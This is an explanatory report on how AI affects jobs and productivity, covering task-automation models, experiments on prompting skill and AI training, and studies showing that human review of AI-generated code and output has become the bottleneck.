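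To apply the model to language models, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 kinds of task. They used an AI model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind, and inferred people's skills from the jobs and wages of Americans in a long-running survey. One kind of task took up more than half the time in only 2 percent of occupations. It is therefore unusual for a job to consist mainly of one kind of task that could be automated, at least when tasks are divided this way.

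In the simulation, language models automate information processing, which is common in office and administrative jobs. People who chose those jobs because they were good at processing information move to other occupations and take large pay cuts. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay and earn more. The biggest gains go to people who enter from other occupations, whose weak information-processing skills used to keep them out.

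Average wages rise in the most exposed occupations, largely because different people now work there. Many of the original workers have left and taken a pay cut, so occupational averages alone make the outcome look better than it was for them.

Freund and Mann assume in their simulation that the price of each occupation's output stays fixed, which means that customers will buy any extra output without a discount. The simulation therefore leaves out layoffs caused by weak demand, which would increase the losses. They also assume that people's skills stay fixed for life, so a file clerk can't learn to handle customers, and the simulation leaves out training that would reduce the losses.

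### Why exposure scores mispredict jobs

Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues indicate that about 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected. Imas stresses in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that many readers have mistaken such figures for forecasts of job losses.

Earlier automation shows that counting an occupation's routine tasks is a poor way to predict its future. In Autor and Thompson's data, the work of typists, bank tellers and mail carriers consisted entirely of routine tasks in 1977. Typists have since almost disappeared, but there are still bank tellers and mail carriers.

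Imas argues that the number of tasks in a job matters as much as the share that AI can do. Suppose automating a task costs a firm $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to pay someone to do them. If the automated task is the only one the worker has left, the firm saves the whole wage. Firms therefore have the most reason to invest in automating jobs with few tasks, even if AI can't quite do those tasks yet.

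By this reasoning, a truck driver is more at risk than a management consultant. The consultant scores higher on AI exposure, but also has to talk to clients, coordinate a team and judge which advice will work. Long-haul drivers mostly drive, and companies such as Aurora and Kodiak already run driverless trucks on some routes. If automated driving becomes reliable and cheap, drivers would have few other tasks to focus on and do better.

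The comparison is a prediction, and it could come true only once driverless trucks can handle bad weather, breakdowns and roadworks. Gans and Goldfarb fault exposure scores for overstating job losses, but the comparison suggests that the scores may also understate the danger to jobs with only one or two tasks.

### The last 10 percent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned of heavy job losses among office workers. In May 2026, he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the remaining work might expand to fill the day, or the same work might need fewer people.

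Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a case and AI takes over nine of them. If the lawyer still spends ten hours on each case, now entirely on strategy and clients, the service improves and nobody loses a job, but the firm saves no labour and has no reason to cut its price. If the lawyer spends one hour on each case, the firm can handle ten times as many cases, and needs that many to keep all its lawyers busy. In Gans's hopeful example, the service gets both better and cheaper. This is possible if the lawyer spends, say, three hours on each case, but each hour AI frees can be used either to improve the service or to make it cheaper, not both.

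If the firm cuts the hours, the number of jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Imas says firms hire more people when this elasticity is above 1. That is true if labour is the only cost and customers get the full saving, but most firms also pay for offices, equipment and software. If lawyers' time makes up 60 percent of the price, cutting that time by nine-tenths lowers the price by only 54 percent.

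With an elasticity of 1.5, clients would then bring 3.2 times as many cases, each needing a tenth of the lawyers' time. The firm would need 68 percent fewer lawyers, even though demand is elastic. For the firm to keep them all, the elasticity would have to be about 3. If AI took over only a fifth of the lawyers' time, an elasticity of about 1.75 would be enough. Amodei's claim is therefore easier to believe at the start of automation than when AI has taken over 90 percent of the lawyers' time, unless much of the saved time goes into better work.

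Gans also expects firms to change which tasks each job includes. When AI reads the scans, a hospital could have one doctor advise other physicians and oversee the AI, or it could split those tasks between two specialists. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), the choice depends on a trade-off. Keeping an easy task in an expert's job uses expensive time, but giving it to someone else means that person has to catch up on what the expert already knows.

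AI can change two jobs by moving a task from one to the other, without automating the task. Suppose a lawyer who costs $200 an hour has a task that takes one hour. An assistant who costs $50 an hour could also do it in an hour, but would first need four hours to learn the background. Handing it over would therefore cost $250, so the lawyer keeps it. If an AI summary cuts the learning time to one hour, handing it over costs only $100, and the task moves to the assistant.

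Gans finds that automating a task tends to split a job when anyone can operate the machine through a standard interface, and may widen the job when the operator needs to know the background to the work. He also finds that protecting a senior job from being broken up can eliminate a junior one. For example, if a senior lawyer keeps the case and uses AI for research that a trainee used to do, the trainee may have no work left, even though the lawyer still does the last 10 percent.

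For that reason, "everyone" is the most doubtful word in Amodei's remark. The claim is also hard to check, because payroll records show wages and hours but not how people spend those hours. Gans suggests recording how much time workers spend on each task before and after a firm adopts AI, and measuring the quality of the work they still do. Without this data, a firm whose staff do much better work can look the same as one where nothing has changed.

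### When machines can nearly do the whole job

The toy job also shows why rising pay doesn't mean a worker's job is safe. The firm would pay a worker at most the difference between what it earns with that person and what it could earn with machines alone. The table uses the same rent of $3,000 per task, and all dollar amounts are per day.

| Machine quality | Earnings after rent, with the worker | Earnings after rent, machines only | Most the firm would pay |
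|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | $391 (no machines) | none | $391 |
| 0.50 | $3,500 | none | $3,500 |
| 0.75 | $33,188 | $19,641 | $13,547 |
| 0.90 | $63,900 | $53,610 | $10,290 |
| 1.00 | $91,000 | $88,000 | $3,000 |

As machines improve, the worker at first becomes more valuable to the firm, because the worker's task multiplies the value of the work the machines do. Once machine quality passes 0.75, the worker's value falls, because what the firm could earn without the worker rises faster than what it earns with the worker. When the machines are perfect, the worker is worth exactly the rent of the one machine that could do the task instead. If that rent fell to $30, the firm would pay the worker at most $30.

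Autor reaches the same conclusion for the whole economy. As long as people do bottleneck tasks, the value of their work grows with output. Once machines can do everything, an hour of human work is worth only the computing power needed to replace it, however much the economy grows.

The change could be sudden for the individual. In the toy job, a worker who earns $10,500 a day is still worth employing when machine quality is 0.89, but not at 0.90. An anonymous reader commenting on Imas's essay similarly warned office workers that they would become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not". A pay cut could save the job for a while.

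Work might also lose some of its value to the worker before any job disappears. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models a developer who publicly demonstrates a machine before licensing it. The demonstration makes human work seem less worthwhile, which can create demand for the machine even when developing it does more harm than good.

Some jobs won't reach this point soon, because the law requires a person to do the last task. Imas and Gans both use radiologists to illustrate the focus mechanism, since AI can read routine scans while doctors spend more time on difficult cases. But West (2025) objects in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* that patients are not legally allowed to replace a human radiologist with AI. Radiologists might have kept their jobs under that rule even if the extra time had not improved their work, so their experience is poor evidence about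 bookkeepers or programmers, who have no such legal protection.

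## Skill in prompting, judging and applying AI output

When AI does only part of a job, people have to instruct it, judge its answers and apply them. Two tax advisers with the same AI subscription can get very different value from it. One uploads the client's accounts, specifies the tax year and notices that the answer relies on a repealed rule, while the other asks a general question and forwards the reply.

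Skill in prompting AI and in judging and applying its output complements AI. If this skill is scarce, it can limit economic output even where AI can do the task, and a better model will help some users much more than others. But if a better model makes up for a user's lack of skill, differences in skill hardly matter. Experiments have found both patterns, depending on the task.

### Changing the prompts when the model changes

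A prompt is the instruction a user gives an AI system. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of a better model depends on "prompt adaptation", which is users changing their prompts to suit the model. They tested this on two tasks with 3,750 people in total.

In the first task, 1,893 people tried to copy a picture by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly gave each person either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Everyone had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned $8 on top of a $4 fee. A computer program scored how similar each image was to the original.

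In the second task, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no original to match, so an AI judge compared nearly 21 million pairs of logos, and the researchers used the wins and losses to score each logo.

DALL-E 3 users did better at both tasks, but their prompts were also about 24 percent longer. The extra words seem to have added description, since the share of nouns and adjectives stayed the same. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 and the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2. The table shows how much each combination improved on DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2. The two tasks have different scales.

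| Prompts written by | Model that ran them | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.748 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 | −0.013 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 | +0.808 |

In the copying task, the old prompts did 0.0084 better on the new model, which is 51 percent of the total gain. The new prompts produced the rest, about 48 percent in the published paper and 49 percent in a 2025 preprint by Jahani and colleagues. For logos, the model accounted for 93 percent of the gain and the prompts for 7 percent, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

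These percentages measure how much of the gain users would lose if they got the new model but kept their old prompting habits. Better prompts alone would not have brought half the gain. On DALL-E 2, the new prompts improved the copies by only 0.0020, or 12 percent of the total gain, and even that could be due to chance. The detailed descriptions helped only once the model could follow them, as one would expect if better prompts and better models are complements.

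The estimate of half is also imprecise. The p-value of 0.024 for the prompting effect implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 90 percent of the total gain.

Jahani and colleagues conclude that prompt adaptation matters most when there is a fixed target. Prompting's share of the improvement exaggerates the difference between copies and logos. The share is small for logos mainly because DALL-E 3, the better model, was so much better at drawing them. Better prompts added about 0.09 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread) to the copies and 0.04 to the logos, while the better model added about 0.10 to the copies and 0.53 to the logos.

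A third group used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. In the copying task, the rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58 percent. GPT-4 tended to add details, which were often wrong because it received only the prompt and not the target picture. In the logo task, the rewriting made no clear difference.

Both image models are now old. The copying experiment took place in December 2023, and the logo experiment used the same two models in mid-2025. Neither version retained earlier prompts, so users couldn't ask for the same picture with a darker sky. Today a user can upload the picture and ask for a copy, which removes most of the need to describe it. The experiments are still good evidence that people may have to change how they work before they get the full benefit of a better model, but the 48 percent shouldn't be applied to current systems.

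### Who gains more from the same AI

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, directly studied differences between users. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could use textbooks, videos, classmates and anything else except a language model. All the students took an exam before and after.

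The ChatGPT group scored 56 percent on the final exam, and the group without it scored 48 percent. These scores cover only the students who finished. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it. The true advantage of ChatGPT was larger than 8 points if the dropouts were mostly weak students, and smaller if they were mostly strong ones.

Anand and Idan found that students' skill in using AI predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, while their grades and first exam scores did not. They call this skill AI interaction competence, the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine both. Students who knew little about the subject gained more than others if they had this competence, and much less if they lacked it.

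That result is striking, but it is unclear how Anand and Idan measured interaction competence. They list it among the things students rated in themselves in the survey before the experiment. In the results, however, they say that students were not asked to rate it and that they inferred it from behaviour, without explaining how. They also report that the effect was statistically significant but not how large it was. Since nobody can assign competence at random, the more competent students may also have been more curious or persistent.

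A roadmap of topics and the order in which to study them seemed to help the weaker users. Beginners who had the roadmap and ChatGPT scored 45 percent on average, with less spread in their scores, compared with 38 percent for beginners who had only ChatGPT. The roadmap helped beginners with low interaction competence most. Both findings fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A fourth hour of study a day made no difference.

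An experiment in Argentina seems at first to contradict this. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. Participants had to read a short report with a figure and a table, then reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4.1.

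Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less education. With AI, both groups scored higher and the gap shrank by three-quarters, to 0.14. The less educated group with AI did much better than the more educated group without it. The effect of using AI may be larger than these results show, because Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

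The two experiments agree more than they seem to, since Anand and Idan also found that AI did not favour students with better grades. The new divide they describe is between people with the same formal qualifications, and it can appear while the gap between education groups narrows. Suppose less educated workers all score 40 without AI and more educated workers all score 60. With AI, those who use it well score 90 and the rest score 70. If half of the less educated group and 60 percent of the more educated group use it well, the averages are 80 and 82. The education gap has fallen from 20 points to 2, but each group now has a 20-point gap between those who use AI well and those who don't.

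The tasks also demanded different amounts of skill. In Argentina, the assistant came with a short tutorial and had the boss's report already loaded. About 64 percent of those who used it pasted its full text into their reply, and this was often good enough. The Texas students had to decide for themselves what to ask over nine hours, in a field many of them didn't know, and then take an exam without ChatGPT.

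Cruces and colleagues also took the assistant away and asked follow-up questions, a test closer to the Texas exam. The less educated group kept a small part of its gain, about 0.17 standard deviations, but still scored 0.20 standard deviations below the more educated group. AI had made these participants much better at answering the email but only slightly better at explaining the problem themselves.

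In the chat logs from Argentina, people in both education groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61 percent of the parts of the task. The more educated users gave slightly more detailed instructions and were more likely to combine the AI's text with their own, but these differences were small. Among participants who spent less time than average on the task, those who asked for help with most of it scored nearly 2 standard deviations higher than those who asked for help with little of it. These are correlations, but handing the AI the whole problem seems to have mattered far more on this task than phrasing the request well.

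Applying AI's answers can be harder than getting them. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, where an AI assistant helped the least skilled agents resolve at least 30 percent more issues per hour and did little for the most experienced. They also cite an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which AI business advice raised profits and revenues for those already doing well and lowered them for those doing badly. One possible reason is that a support agent needs little skill to use a suggested reply to the question at hand, while an entrepreneur has to work out which advice suits the business.

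### Whether training helps

Most workers have had no training in these skills. In Ipsos' *The Path to AI Fluency* (2026), a Google-commissioned survey of 4,464 US employees, 14 percent said their employer had offered AI training in the past year. In businesses with fewer than 500 employees, the share was 8 percent. About 37 percent had received guidance on using AI, and 40 percent used it at work.

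Ipsos classes 5 percent of employees as "AI fluent", meaning that they have reorganised much of their work around AI or use it every week for at least eight purposes. This definition measures how much people use AI more than how well they use it. Fluent employees save a median of eight hours a week by their own estimate, compared with three for other users. Employees who had received training were almost 3.5 times as likely to be fluent, but employers may offer training mainly where AI is already useful. Even if training caused the whole difference, only about 13 percent of trained employees are fluent by these figures.

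*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The experiment is a better test of two kinds of training, though it doesn't compare training with no training. It involved 388 employees in 194 pairs, all of whom had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The researchers all work for Microsoft.

In the first task, each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half of the pairs could work as they liked. The other half had to meet by video, talk the plan through and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Pairs following this fixed procedure scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, and the other pairs scored 15.6. Of the 97 pairs in each group, 71 with the procedure and 93 without it handed in a plan.

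The procedure looks harmful, but several things may exaggerate the effect. All the pairs who followed it worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning. The AI model that graded the plans favoured long ones, and adjusting for length reduces the difference from 5.0 points to 3.3. Partners in many pairs also had trouble connecting to each other. Yet even the pairs who managed to meet and use Copilot together scored well below those who were not asked to follow the procedure, so technical trouble does not fully explain the difference.

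In the second task, employees worked alone on a response to concerns about AI, such as privacy and job losses. The morning group first had ordinary training in Copilot's features. The afternoon group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", to give it context as they would a smart intern, and to keep refining its answers. The morning group averaged 17.3 out of 20 and the afternoon group 18.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

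The test could hardly have found a difference in average scores, because 68 percent of all documents got full marks (a ceiling effect). This happened partly because the AI graded generously. It gave a sample of the same kind of document 17.3 points on average, while human graders gave 11.8. Farach and colleagues therefore also compared the share of people who got full marks, which was 77 percent with the thought-partner training and 62 percent with the ordinary training. The difference was statistically significant, but they chose this comparison after seeing the scores.

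Gap Inc.'s *Pioneering study highlights how mindset* (2026), a press release, describes the first group as "twice as likely" to produce top-quality work, which confuses odds with probability. The odds of full marks were about twice as high in the first group (67 to 20) as in the other (76 to 47). The probabilities were 77 percent and 62 percent, so the first group was only 1.25 times as likely to get full marks.

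Even the 1.25 leaves out everyone who handed in nothing, which was more than half of the thought-partner group and over a third of the other. Of the 194 people assigned to each kind of training, 67 got full marks for their document after the thought-partner training and 76 after the ordinary training. The experiment therefore can't support a claim that the thought-partner training was better. It doesn't show that it was worse either, because some of those who gave up may have been tired from the video procedure. The afternoon group also became keener on experimenting with AI, but its members' interest was low after the first task and was probably just recovering.

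Anand and Idan recommend training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, but they didn't test any. They tested a roadmap that gave beginners a plan for what to learn and left them free to prompt as they liked. The procedure at Gap dictated how people should work with the AI, and their work got worse. The two experiments are too different to establish a rule, but a firm choosing between the two approaches would do better to start with the roadmap.

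### Whether better models make the skill obsolete

The case for obsolescence is easiest to see in a formula that Jahani and colleagues use for tasks with a perfect answer:

$$Q = 1-e^{-\theta s x}$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the result, where 1 is perfect, $\theta$ is the model's capability, $s$ is the user's skill and $x$ is the effort put into the prompt. If each unit of effort costs the user $k$, the best choice of effort gives a quality of $1-k/(\theta s)$.

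For example, at a cost of 0.05, a user with a skill of 1 reaches a quality of 75 percent with a weak model ($\theta$ of 0.2), while a user with a skill of 0.5 reaches 50 percent. With a strong model ($\theta$ of 0.8), they reach 94 and 88 percent. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 6 because the more skilled user was already closer to perfect.

The experiments fit this pattern. In both the copying and the logo task, the gain from DALL-E 3 was nearly twice as large at the 10th percentile of scores as at the 90th. Low scores can also come from bad luck or lack of effort, so this is only indirect evidence about skill.

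The formula predicts effort less well. For most values, it implies that people with a better model will put less effort into their prompts, but DALL-E 3 users wrote longer prompts. It also assumes that the task stays the same. People with a better model may attempt something harder, such as a whole market study instead of a paragraph, and the gap between skilled and unskilled users can then widen again.

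A direct test would run instructions from skilled and unskilled users on both an old model and a current AI agent, then compare the gap in results between the two groups on each system. The participants in Texas and Argentina used chatbots, not agents that work alone for hours, so we must partly infer how the spread of agents will affect the skill. The effect is probably different for prompting, judging and applying output.

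Tricks of wording are the most likely to lose their value. Jahani and colleagues, citing two papers from 2025, say that a prompt that works well on one version of a model may fail on the next. A worker who has memorised phrases that work may have to start again after every upgrade. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, a 2025 position paper, takes the other side and argues that prompting is "the essential ingredient in the emerging area of AI agents", though this is an argument and not an experimental result. The claim may well be true of the developers who write an agent's standing instructions, but if they do that well, the people who use the agent will need fewer tricks of their own.

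Saying what you want is harder to automate. In the copying task, GPT-4 could write more fluent prompts than most participants, but it had no information about which picture they were copying, and its changes to their prompts did more harm than good. A model can only infer a goal that the user hasn't stated. Newer models infer such goals more accurately, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also handles corrections better.

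But a wrong guess can also waste more time when an agent works alone for longer. If a chatbot misunderstands one request in five and each misunderstanding wastes ten minutes, the average loss is two minutes per request. If an agent misunderstands only one request in 20 but works for two hours before anyone notices, the average loss is six minutes. An agent that asks a question before it starts could avoid much of this loss, provided the user knows the answer.

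Supplying context is somewhere in between. The assistant in Argentina had the report from the start, which may be one reason less educated users did so well with it. An agent that can search a firm's files will find much of what users now have to paste in, but not what nobody has written down.

People need to know a subject to spot errors in AI output, and a better model doesn't give them that knowledge. In a study in Argentina, people who got a lot of help from an AI assistant scored about equally well whether they spent a long or a short time on the task. But when they later had to explain the cause of the problem to the boss without the assistant, those who had spent longer scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the follow-up questions. Some of them may simply have been more diligent. Still, if the assistant had been wrong about the cause, the quick users would probably have been less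 likely to notice.

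## Human review and attention as limits on AI output

Even a person who is good at spotting mistakes can check only a limited amount of work in a day. If AI drafts a contract in two minutes and a lawyer needs an hour to check it, verification becomes the bottleneck task, and the number of contracts a firm can send out depends on its lawyers' hours.

### The cost of making and the cost of checking

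*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a model around two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and AI systems draw on more knowledge. The cost of verifying the result falls slowly because checking takes human time and experience, and some mistakes show up only months later. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap", and they expect it to widen. Nobody knows whether the output people can't afford to check is sound, even if it looks fine.

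A simple example shows how checking limits output. An analyst who writes a report in ten hours finishes four in a 40-hour week. If AI writes the drafts instantly and the analyst needs two hours to check each one, the analyst can finish 20, and a faster AI won't raise that number. Better drafts will, if some of them fail the check and have to come back. The number of finished reports is

$$N=\frac{H\,(1-r)}{c}$$

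where $H$ is the hours available for checking, $c$ is the hours per check and $r$ is the share of drafts that fail. (This assumes that a redrafted report needs another full check and fails as often as a new one.) If half the drafts fail, the analyst finishes ten reports a week. If a quarter fail, the number is 15.

Catalini and colleagues sort work by the cost of automating it and the cost of checking the result. Firms can safely automate a task when AI does it cheaply and checking is affordable. When AI is cheap but checking is too expensive, the task falls in what they call the "runaway risk zone". Having an agent rewrite a bank's payment software overnight might be one such task. People keep the work that is hard to automate, whether or not it is easy to check.

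According to the model, chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because users can judge the output in seconds. But early AI models couldn't do much else, which would also explain the pattern.

Verification may take less human time than the model implies, because firms can check a random sample of the output, as factories do with bolts. If 5 percent of invoices contain an error, a sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one bad invoice, which would show the firm that it has a problem. Sampling works much less well for rare disasters. If only one invoice in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 50 has a 5 percent chance of including it. Software tests can also check some kinds of work without human time. Catalini and colleagues want firms to invest in such tools, so they don't regard the limit as fixed either.

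### More code, but little more finished software

Software companies are a good place to test the argument because their tools record each step. A programmer saves small changes, called commits, and bundles them into a pull request. A colleague reviews it and either approves it or sends it back for revision.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed this process at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Its data covers about 300 million work events and 700,000 workers, and comes from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data combines staff records, code, calendars, AI tool usage and task lists from systems such as Jira. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not review its scientific content.

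Chen and Stratton estimated AI's effect by comparing firms that adopted it at different times. Suppose one firm gets coding agents in January and a similar firm gets them in July. If code output grows by 40 percent at the first firm by June and by 10 percent at the second, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points. The method works only if code output would have grown at the same rate at both firms without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that it would have, because much of the difference in timing comes from how long security reviews, legal approval and pilot projects take.

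They estimated separate effects for AI assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, and for agents, which complete longer tasks partly on their own.

| Change after adoption | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | small, not significant | small, not significant |

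Finished work here means tasks whose code is running in the product, and whole projects or features. The estimates rule out agents increasing finished work by more than 12 percent. Any percentage increase in finished work is therefore less than about 40 percent of the increase in lines of code, and less than about half of the increase in pull requests. An increase of 8 or 10 percent would still be useful and would fit the data, so Slashdot's headline, *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), goes too far.

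Counting tasks could miss a gain in output if firms took on bigger tasks after getting AI. To check this, Chen and Stratton trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no change in the average predicted time.

The study traces most of the lost gain to review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the study, requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size. That suggests the drafts got worse as well as more numerous.

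Draft quality strongly affects how much reviewing a team must do, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a team submits 100 pull requests a month and reviewers send back 20 percent in each round, so the team needs 125 reviews. If pull requests rise by 23 percent and the share sent back doubles to 40 percent, the team needs 205 reviews. That is 64 percent more, whereas the extra volume alone would have added 23 percent.

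A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a project where the only person who could approve changes was a senior engineer who had time to look at the junior's code about once a week. Adding agents to that project would mostly lengthen the review queue, while letting a second person approve changes would help immediately.

Pipeline Mag also raises the rival explanation that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages. If they did so around the time they adopted agents, part of the slowdown would come from the rules. Reviewers might also be stricter with code they know a machine wrote. In either case, review would still be the bottleneck, but worse drafts would account for less of the slowdown.

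The study is also limited because every firm in it uses Jellyfish, and because counts of finished tasks don't measure what those tasks are worth to customers. Chen and Stratton measure adoption by firm, but many engineers at an adopting firm may hardly use the tools, which makes the effects on both code and finished work look smaller. Some projects that engineers began with agents would not have been finished by March 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026, covering 445 million events at 655 firms. Woodruff had argued that people can't read code as fast as AI now produces it, and says the new version supports this.

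Chen and Stratton found no clear effect on jobs. For agents, the data rules out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in firms' total employment, measured by the number of people who list the firm on LinkedIn. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent, so a firm could have cut one engineering job in ten because of AI without the study detecting it.

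*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a second study with a similar result, compares several generations of AI coding tools. According to Eastwood's summary in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, the tools led to much more code but a smaller rise in software releases, because AI helps most at the start of the process and people do the later steps. The researchers expect better AI to ease those later steps too.

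Jellyfish's own figures look more favourable. ZenML's *Large-Scale Analysis of AI Coding Tool Adoption and Productivity Impact* (2025) reports that Jellyfish analysed 20 million pull requests in 2025 and found that companies merged about twice as many with full AI adoption. The time from starting a change to completing it fell by 24 percent, but reviews could still have become slower. For example, if coding a change falls from three days to one and a half while its review rises from one day to one and a half, the total falls by a quarter.

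By June 2026, Jellyfish's head of research was reporting that teams were submitting twice as many pull requests, but that the share of AI-generated ones they merged had fallen from 80 to 60 percent, according to Tessl's *Why Developers Hit a Wall at 4 AI Agents* (2026). If those rates applied to all of a team's pull requests, the number merged would rise by 50 percent, while the number rejected, which people also have to read, would quadruple.

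### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

Most of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data were adding agents to an existing way of working. Anthropic has gone much further. In its October 2026 study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

By August, agents that employees had started and were directing worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. The count adds up the hours of all the helper agents that a session starts, so one person could generate ten agent hours in an hour. It leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. The ratios also assume that employees work 40 hours a week. If they work 60, the six-to-one ratio falls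 to four to one. An agent hour isn't worth a fixed amount of human work, so the ratio is a better measure of how much people use agents than of how much the agents achieve.

Output also rose. Commits per engineer were about five times as high as six months earlier, sales staff closed more deals, and the company processed more contracts. To separate the effect of AI from the company's rapid growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't, and tracked each person over time. The adopters produced much more code. Within 90 days, colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code as often as handwritten code that the same person had committed in the same month to the same part of the codebase.

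That is fairly good evidence that agents don't only produce rubbish, at least at a company with skilled users and the newest models. But people reverse code only when they notice something wrong with it, and 90 days may be too short to find a subtle flaw. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes two of the study's warnings, that more code doesn't necessarily mean better business results and that engineers chose when to adopt the tools. Commits are also the kind of early output that rose at Chen and Stratton's firms without a clear rise in finished work, so we can't tell from a fivefold increase in commits how much more finished software Anthropic releases.

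Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that Claude agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Anthropic employees' sessions waiting for a person to respond. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer, objects in the blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

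The objection is a good one. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes and then needs ten minutes of an engineer's attention. An engineer with two agents completes six rounds an hour, and each agent spends half its time waiting on the engineer. With five agents, the engineer still completes six rounds an hour, but each agent waits 80 percent of the time. So the 80 percent figure supports the claim that people are the bottleneck, but it doesn't measure how much output the company is losing. An idle agent may also cost very little.

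Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein gives the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

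An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through 9 percent of the output. Much of it, such as the notes an agent makes while working or code that automated tests can check, probably doesn't need a reader. But checking a contract or a calculation takes far longer than reading it at 250 words a minute. Judging by the table, line-by-line checking is impossible in engineering and would be a heavy burden in the legal department.

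Employees have responded by managing the agents instead of reading everything. This work, called "meta-work" in the study, includes writing standing instructions, planning for groups of agents, building dashboards and having one agent review another. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, its share of employees' sessions with Claude rose from 10 to 22 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. It was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29 percent. These shares are rough because an automated classifier produced them from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, and they measure sessions rather than hours.

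Meta-work can ease the limit on human attention if one good instruction improves a hundred later outputs. It can also use up the time that agents save. Hochstein cites an engineer who compared the agents to children who ask for a juice box to be opened as urgently as they report a bleeding finger. The engineer has to stop and check each request. An agent that could rank its own requests by urgency would save attention even if its code were no better.

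The median employee also spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. The company's growth explains part of the increase, but even technical staff who manage nobody spend 16 percent more. Wilmers and colleagues think people are spending more time on strategy, which takes more conversation. Some of the saved time does go to customers. One employee told the researchers that automation had made room for 30 percent more client meetings.

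### Fewer juniors, and where reviewers come from

Catalini and colleagues worry that AI will reduce the supply of future reviewers, a problem they call the "missing junior loop". Junior staff learn to recognise a bad contract or a fragile program by writing many contracts and programs themselves. If AI does that work, fewer people will gain the experience to check AI's output later.

Anthropic's hiring fits the first half of that account. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of all technical staff. Their share barely changed in non-technical departments. About one in three machine learning managers and one in five software engineering managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. Managers now look more for judgment and the ability to work independently, and less for technical knowledge.

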